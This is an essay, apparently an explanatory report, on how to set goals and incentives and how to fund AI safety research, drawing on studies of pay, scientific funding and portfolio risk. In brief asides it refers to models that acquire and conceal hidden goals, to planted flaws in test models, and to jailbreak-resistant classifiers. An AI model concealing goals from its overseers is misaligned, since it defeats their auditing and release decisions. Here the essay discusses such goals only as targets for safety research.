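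Staff at one plant that makes Lexus cars had to cut costs and build cars faster with almost no new investment and no loss of quality. On one part of the assembly line, a group leader and four team leaders spent three months redesigning every job. They could do this because the line already ran more than 98% of the time and they saw the effect of each change almost immediately. Womack was a guest at the plant and gives no figures for the savings, so the story doesn't prove that passing the goals down worked. But it does suggest that leaders could sensibly pass down goals for the work that supports research and let people closer to the experiments choose which ones to run.

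High-quality test models for safety research have been scarce and slow to build. A company could set a goal of building 50 varied ones within a year and pass it down to several departments, because people know how to make them and can agree on who supplies the computers, training data and reviewers. But no department can promise what auditors will have learned from the models by a given date.

The same test applies to other work. Company goals can be passed down for extending a monitor to every internal platform, keeping complete logs, fixing known weaknesses and securing data centres, because the methods exist and the main difficulty is getting several departments to act. Research into whether planted flaws resemble real ones, or how weak systems could supervise stronger ones, doesn't suit this approach. Leaders can give such projects money, staff and a date for deciding whether to continue,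 but a target for what they will find would be a guess.

Work can move from the second group to the first. Before Anthropic's researchers had a classifier that resisted universal jailbreaks without refusing too many ordinary requests, demanding one by the end of the quarter would have meant setting a target for a discovery. Now that they have one, and an automated attacker that can test it in a day or two, the same demand is a reasonable quarterly goal for an engineering team.

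## How can research be steered when its results cannot be predicted?

A company that can't predict what its researchers will find can still reward them for raising something it can measure, such as the number of papers they publish or their benchmark scores. Such rewards can make the measure less reliable, an effect known as Goodhart's law. They can also harm unmeasured work, even if the measure stays accurate and nobody cheats.

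### What a reward does to the other task

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain this with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests didn't cover. In the model, an employee divides effort between two tasks, but the employer can measure only one of them. The employer pays a salary plus a bonus that rises with the measured result. The employee also likes the job enough to do some of both tasks without a bonus. The argument then has four steps:

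1. The employee adds hours to each task until one more hour costs them as much, in tiredness or lost free time, as they gain from it.
2. The bonus raises what they gain from an hour of measured work, so they do more of it.
3. They are now busier, so any further hour costs them more, whichever task they spend it on.
4. The gain from an hour of unmeasured work hasn't changed, so they do less of it.

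Suppose a safety researcher on a fixed salary spends 20 hours a week raising benchmark scores and 20 hours finding out why models fail. For every two hours a bonus adds to the benchmark work, the researcher spends one hour less finding out why models fail.

| Bonus for benchmark scores | Hours on benchmarks | Hours on understanding failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Small | 28 | 16 | 44 |
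| Medium | 36 | 12 | 48 |
| Large | 44 | 8 | 52 |

A manager would see longer hours and better scores, and would probably conclude that the bonus was working. Whether it is depends on what the lost hours were worth. In the model, the best bonus has the same sign as

B₁ − k × B₂

where B₁ is the value to the employer of another hour of measured work, B₂ is the value of another hour of unmeasured work, and k is the number of unmeasured hours lost for each measured hour gained. Here k is ½, so the company should pay no bonus if an hour spent understanding failures is worth more than twice an hour spent on benchmarks.

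In the extreme case, the employee doesn't care how their hours are split between the tasks, so even a tiny bonus for the measured task draws all their effort to it. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the unmeasured task is essential, the employer should in this case pay a fixed salary, however accurate the measure is. But k can also be negative, which means that work on each task makes the other easier. For example, if researchers can only raise a score by reading failed transcripts and working out what went wrong, a bonus for the score increases effort on both tasks.

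Another option under the model is to put measurable and unmeasurable tasks into separate jobs. An AI developer could give one team targets for benchmark scores and pay another a fixed salary to study failures. This works less well if the people who improve the scores need to understand the failures. It fails if the second team's promotions unofficially depend on scores.

As evidence, Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains. Franchise owners keep at least 90% of any extra sales, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus. An owner loses money if the restaurant declines, but a manager on a sales bonus might not. This pattern fits the theory but doesn't rule out other explanations, and running a restaurant is much more predictable than research.

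### Evidence on tolerating failure

In that model, the employee knows how to do both tasks, but researchers often have to choose between improving a method that works and trying one that may not. *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested how pay affects this choice. Participants ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location, price and recipe from more than six million combinations. In a letter, the previous manager described a fairly profitable strategy in the business district and said he had never tried anywhere else. The best location was by the school, but it needed a very different recipe and price, so someone who moved there would usually earn less at first.

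Ederer and Manso randomly assigned people to different pay schemes. Of three groups of about 50 people each, one received a fixed wage, one received half of all their profits, and one received half of their profits from the last ten rounds only. Two larger groups also received half of their profits from the last ten rounds, but the game ended after ten rounds for anyone whose early profits were too low. In one of these two groups, people whose game ended early received compensation.

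| Pay | Share of early rounds spent away from the business district | Ended at the best location |
|---|---|---|
| Half of all profits | 51% | 40% |
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Half of profits from the last ten rounds | 82% | 80% |
| The same, with dismissal for low early profits | 47% | 45% |
| The same, with dismissal and compensation | 59% | 65% |

People paid a share of all profits mostly adjusted the old manager's recipe. Those on a fixed wage explored somewhat more but less systematically. Only 55% of them kept careful records, compared with 82% of those paid for later profits. The group paid for later profits also earned the most for the stand overall, averaging 111 units per round, against 102 for the fixed-wage group and 96 for the group paid a share of all profits.

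The results for the two dismissal groups are less certain because the last column leaves out people whose game ended early, who made up 18% and 27% of those groups. When Ederer and Manso included everyone and looked at choices just after the tenth round, dismissal still clearly reduced success, but the benefit of compensation could have been due to chance.

The experiment's design also favours exploration, because the best location was one the previous manager had never tried. If the business district had been best, the people who explored most would have wasted the most time. Sessions lasted about an hour and paid $24 on average, so participants were not risking their careers. *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”* (Huang, 2025) is a registered repeat of the experiment with at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States. The registry entry, last updated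 in March 2026, lists the study as still running.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) provides similar evidence from real scientists, comparing two ways of funding biology in the United States. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) typically funded a specific project for three to five years and was unforgiving at renewal. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) chose people instead of projects, usually for five years, and let them change direction. It was lenient at the first review and gave anyone it dropped two more years of funding. About 16% of its investigators lost their appointment at the first review and 28% of the rest at the second. Scientists who had published more were more likely to survive the second review, but not the first.

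HHMI picks outstanding scientists, so simply comparing them with other scientists would make the effects of their talent look like effects of the funding. Azoulay and colleagues therefore compared 73 HHMI investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 biologists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. They dropped people without a good match, gave more weight to prize winners who resembled HHMI investigators, and compared how each group's output changed.

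| Papers | Estimated effect of an HHMI appointment |
|---|---|
| All | 39% more |
| Among the 5% most cited | 55% more |
| Among the 1% most cited | 97% more |
| Cited less than anything the scientist had published before | 35% more |

The increase in failures is what you would expect if the scientists took bigger risks, and it is harder to explain if HHMI had simply chosen better people. The extra output took four to five years to appear, so an evaluator who compared the groups after two years would have found no benefit.

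The appointments weren't random, though, and HHMI's judges may have recognised who was about to do something original. HHMI also gave its scientists generous budgets and expert feedback, so the study can't isolate the effect of tolerating failure. HHMI's scientists did not publish more papers per dollar than scientists funded by the NIH. Azoulay and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to less exceptional scientists, and that good feedback would be hard to provide on a larger scale.

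Both studies support giving researchers time before judging their results, but they don't show how much time a safety team should get. Five years was reasonable in biology, but a five-year appointment made in 2026 would run well past March 2028, when OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher. A safety team may need protection for as long as it takes to make one or two serious attempts at a problem, which might be months.

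### Asking experts about the work

If results take years, reviewers can judge the research itself. A US law of 1993 required federal agencies to set goals and report on their performance every year, which was awkward for agencies that fund basic science. The National Academies' *Evaluating Federal Research Programs* (1999) recommended dividing the problem. An agency that wants cheaper solar power can check each year whether its applied research has lowered the cost of solar cells. For basic research, it should ask experts about three things:

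- Quality: other specialists judge whether the work is good.
- Relevance: a panel that includes likely users of the results judges whether the work bears on the agency's mission.
- Leadership: international experts judge, every few years, how the country's research compares with the best elsewhere.

The report's main example is satellite navigation, which grew out of studies of atomic structure before the Second World War. A yearly review could have established that the physics was excellent, but not that it would eventually be used for navigation. This is a good argument against demanding practical results every year. It is weaker evidence that quality predicts usefulness, because such examples leave out excellent research that never had a practical use.

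A safety team could use the same questions. For a project on hidden goals, the relevance panel should include the people who decide whether to release a model, since they can say what evidence would change their decision. Asking about leadership is less useful, because a team can lead the world in a method that does nothing to reduce risk. The National Academies' *Implementing the Government Performance and Results Act for Research* (2001) found that even the agencies mostly ignored leadership, though it still considered expert panels the most effective way to evaluate research.

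The 1999 report acknowledges concerns about conflicts of interest, lack of independence and elitism. It recommends that agencies balance the most knowledgeable reviewers against the most independent ones. This is difficult in AI safety because many of the people who know enough to review a developer's research are current or former employees of that developer, or work for a competitor.

Reviewers can also be too cautious. In 1980, the NIH's reviewers liked two of the three projects that the geneticist Mario Capecchi proposed, but advised him to drop the third, which was to develop a way of altering chosen genes in mammals. He put most of the grant money into it anyway, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work. Azoulay and colleagues use this story to illustrate the kind of research that strict funding can discourage. It doesn't show that reviewers are usually wrong, because people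 rarely tell stories about scientists who ignored good advice and failed.

### Asking the researchers what they expect

George Heilmeier, who ran the American military research agency DARPA in the 1970s, expected anyone who wanted funding to answer a short list of questions. DARPA still uses them. The answers below are for an invented project.

| Heilmeier's question | A possible answer |
|---|---|
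| What are you trying to do, without jargon? | Find goals that a model picked up by accident and conceals |
| How do people do it now, and what are the limits? | Auditing agents find many planted flaws, but do badly when models learned them from example conversations |
| What is new, and why might it work? | We compare the model's internal activity before and after each stage of training, when a new goal may leave a trace |
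| Who cares, and what difference would success make? | Staff who approve releases could put more trust in a clean audit |
| What are the risks? | The traces may be too faint, or ordinary learning may look the same |
| What will it cost, and how long will it take? | Four people for a year, and $2 million of computing power |
| What are the midterm and final exams? | After six months, beat ordinary prompting on flaws learned from conversations; after a year, find known faults in released models without being told what they are |

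The exams make the list more than a formality because they define failure in advance and someone outside the team can run them. But the applicant writes the answers, so a persuasive writer has an advantage. The questions also suit people who already know what they want to build. The chemists who discovered nuclear fission could hardly have explained beforehand what difference their experiments would make. A company that funds only projects with good answers to every question will miss discoveries like that, so it should probably set aside some money for open-ended exploration.

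### Stopping rules and scored forecasts

A company can also use a midterm exam to decide whether a project gets the rest of its money. Suppose a long shot costs $10 million and has a 5% chance of success. With $100 million, the company can fund ten and expect 0.5 successes. It could instead spend $1 million on the first stage of each project and provide the other $9 million only if the project passes the exam. If 80% of the projects that would eventually succeed pass, along with 20% of the rest, about 23% of all projects continue and the average cost falls to about $3.1 million. The company can then start about 32 projects and expect 1.3 successes, even though the exam ends one in five of the projects that would have succeeded.

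The benefit of staging depends on how well the early test separates good projects from bad ones. If the test passes half of each, the company can start 18 projects but expects only about 0.45 successes, slightly fewer than if it had funded ten in full.

The early test can also change what people attempt. In the lemonade experiment, the threat of dismissal for low early profits cut success from 80% to 45%. Ederer and Manso note that this effect depends on people being able to reach the profit threshold without exploring. A safety team that must show a better benchmark score in three months can likewise pass by adjusting a familiar method. A better rule would be to check whether the team has run an experiment that could have shown its new idea to be wrong, and what the result was.

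The company should set the rule for stopping a project before the project starts, because people who have spent a year on an idea can nearly always find a reason to continue. It should also assure researchers that if their project is stopped, they will move to another with their salary and reputation intact, so that they have less reason to hide a bad result. Google DeepMind's limit of about two weeks for finding out whether a direction is promising works partly because little is lost if it isn't.

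Managers can learn whose expectations to trust by recording forecasts and scoring them later. Before each test, the team and a few outsiders write down the probability that the method will pass. If a team gives 60% to each of 20 tests, about 12 should pass. If only five do, the manager should discount the team's next forecast. OKRs and similar methods record whether a team reached its goal, but a forecast also records how likely success seemed beforehand, so managers needn't blame a team for failing a test it had a 20% chance of passing by its own estimate.

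Forecasts of long shots are much harder to check. If 20 independent projects each have a 5% chance of success, there is a 36% chance that none succeeds, so a lack of successes is weak evidence that the forecasts were wrong. Forecasting intermediate results is more useful because they arrive sooner and are more likely to be achieved. But a team can get an excellent score by forecasting only near-certain results, so someone else should choose the questions. Nobody can score the most important forecast, which is how much a successful method would reduce the risk of catastrophe.

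### Betting on several possible worlds

Research also depends on assumptions that no single project can test, such as how hard alignment is. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) describes three broad possibilities. If alignment is easy, existing training methods are nearly enough, and much of the remaining risk comes from misuse and AI's effects on society. If it is of intermediate difficulty, developers can make powerful AI safe, but only with a great deal of scientific work. If it is close to impossible, the most valuable research would prove that, so that governments and companies could stop building dangerous systems.

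Anthropic didn't know whether making AI safe would be easy, very hard or somewhere in between, so it planned a portfolio of research for all three cases. It put the most emphasis on work that could make intermediate cases go well. A portfolio makes sense because different cases call for different projects. Better training on human feedback might be enough in the easy case, but a convincing demonstration that such training produces hidden goals would be worth more in the hardest one.

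But a list of possibilities doesn't determine how much to spend on each, and a company may neglect the one that is worst for its business. A developer has much more reason to fund methods that make its models safer to sell than to look for proof that it shouldn't build those models. Outsiders could check for such neglect if the company published the share of its safety budget that goes to each possibility.

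### Ten safe projects or ten long shots

A portfolio of projects can mislead the people who judge it. Suppose safe projects and long shots cost the same. A safe project has an 80% chance of cutting the risk of catastrophe by 1%, for an expected cut of 0.8%. A long shot has a 5% chance of cutting it by 30%, for an expected cut of 1.5%.

Funding a long shot can reduce the risk of catastrophe more than funding a safe project, even though the long shot will probably achieve nothing. If the risk starts at 10%, funding one safe project lowers the overall chance of catastrophe to 9.92%, and funding one long shot lowers it to 9.85%. Investors often accept a lower average return for more certainty, but that reasoning doesn't apply here because the quantity being reduced is already a probability.

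With ten independent projects of each kind, and each success removing its share of whatever risk remains, the results are:

| | Ten safe projects | Ten long shots |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cut in risk | 7.7% | 14.0% |
| Chance that no project succeeds | About 1 in 10 million | 60% |
| Chance of cutting risk by at least 30% | None | 40% |

The 60% is 0.95¹⁰, the chance that all ten long shots fail, so the better portfolio will usually look worse. Suppose the company starts ten new projects of each kind every year, learns the results by December, and closes any programme that goes a year without a success. The safe programme will almost certainly survive, but the long shots have a 60% chance of closing after the first year and only a 6% chance of lasting three years. If each project needs several years, as the HHMI scientists' work did, the company will close the long shots at the first review,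 however good they are.

This comparison depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If all ten long shots rely on the same idea and succeed or fail together, the chance that none works rises from 60% to 95%. The expected cut falls from 14% to about 5%, because most of the successes overlap, and the safe portfolio is then better. Ten teams using different methods may still succeed or fail together, for example if every method requires models to write down their reasoning honestly.

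### Telling a reasonable bet from a bad one

Someone with a hopeless project would also say that most long shots fail. The long shots in the example are worth funding only if their chance of success is above about 2.7%, because 2.7% of 30% is 0.8%, the same as a safe project. A manager can't tell from ten failures whether the chance is 5% or 1%. Ten failures in a row happen 60% of the time if it is 5%, and 90% of the time if it is 1%. A manager who thought both equally likely beforehand should now put the probability of the lower figure at about 60%, which is a weak reason to close the programme.

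A manager can check separately how much a project could cut risk and how likely it is to succeed. A project can't cut total risk by 30% unless it addresses sources of harm that make up at least 30% of the total, so the team should be able to name those sources. Someone outside the team can estimate the chance of success from how often similar attempts have worked. If the project depends on four independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, its overall chance is about 6%. If each step has a 30% chance, the overall chance is under 1%, and the project is a bad bet unless success would be worth far more.

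After a failure, the manager can check how the team worked. Suppose two teams each spend a year looking for a way to detect hidden goals, and neither succeeds. One tested its method after six months, found it did no better than ordinary prompting, and tried the one change it had planned for that case. It then stopped and published the results so other teams would know not to repeat the attempt. The other team changed its test twice after disappointing results, gave a new explanation each time, and can't name a result that would have made it give up. The first team may deserve money for another long shot, but the second should have to agree on a test with an outsider before it gets any more.
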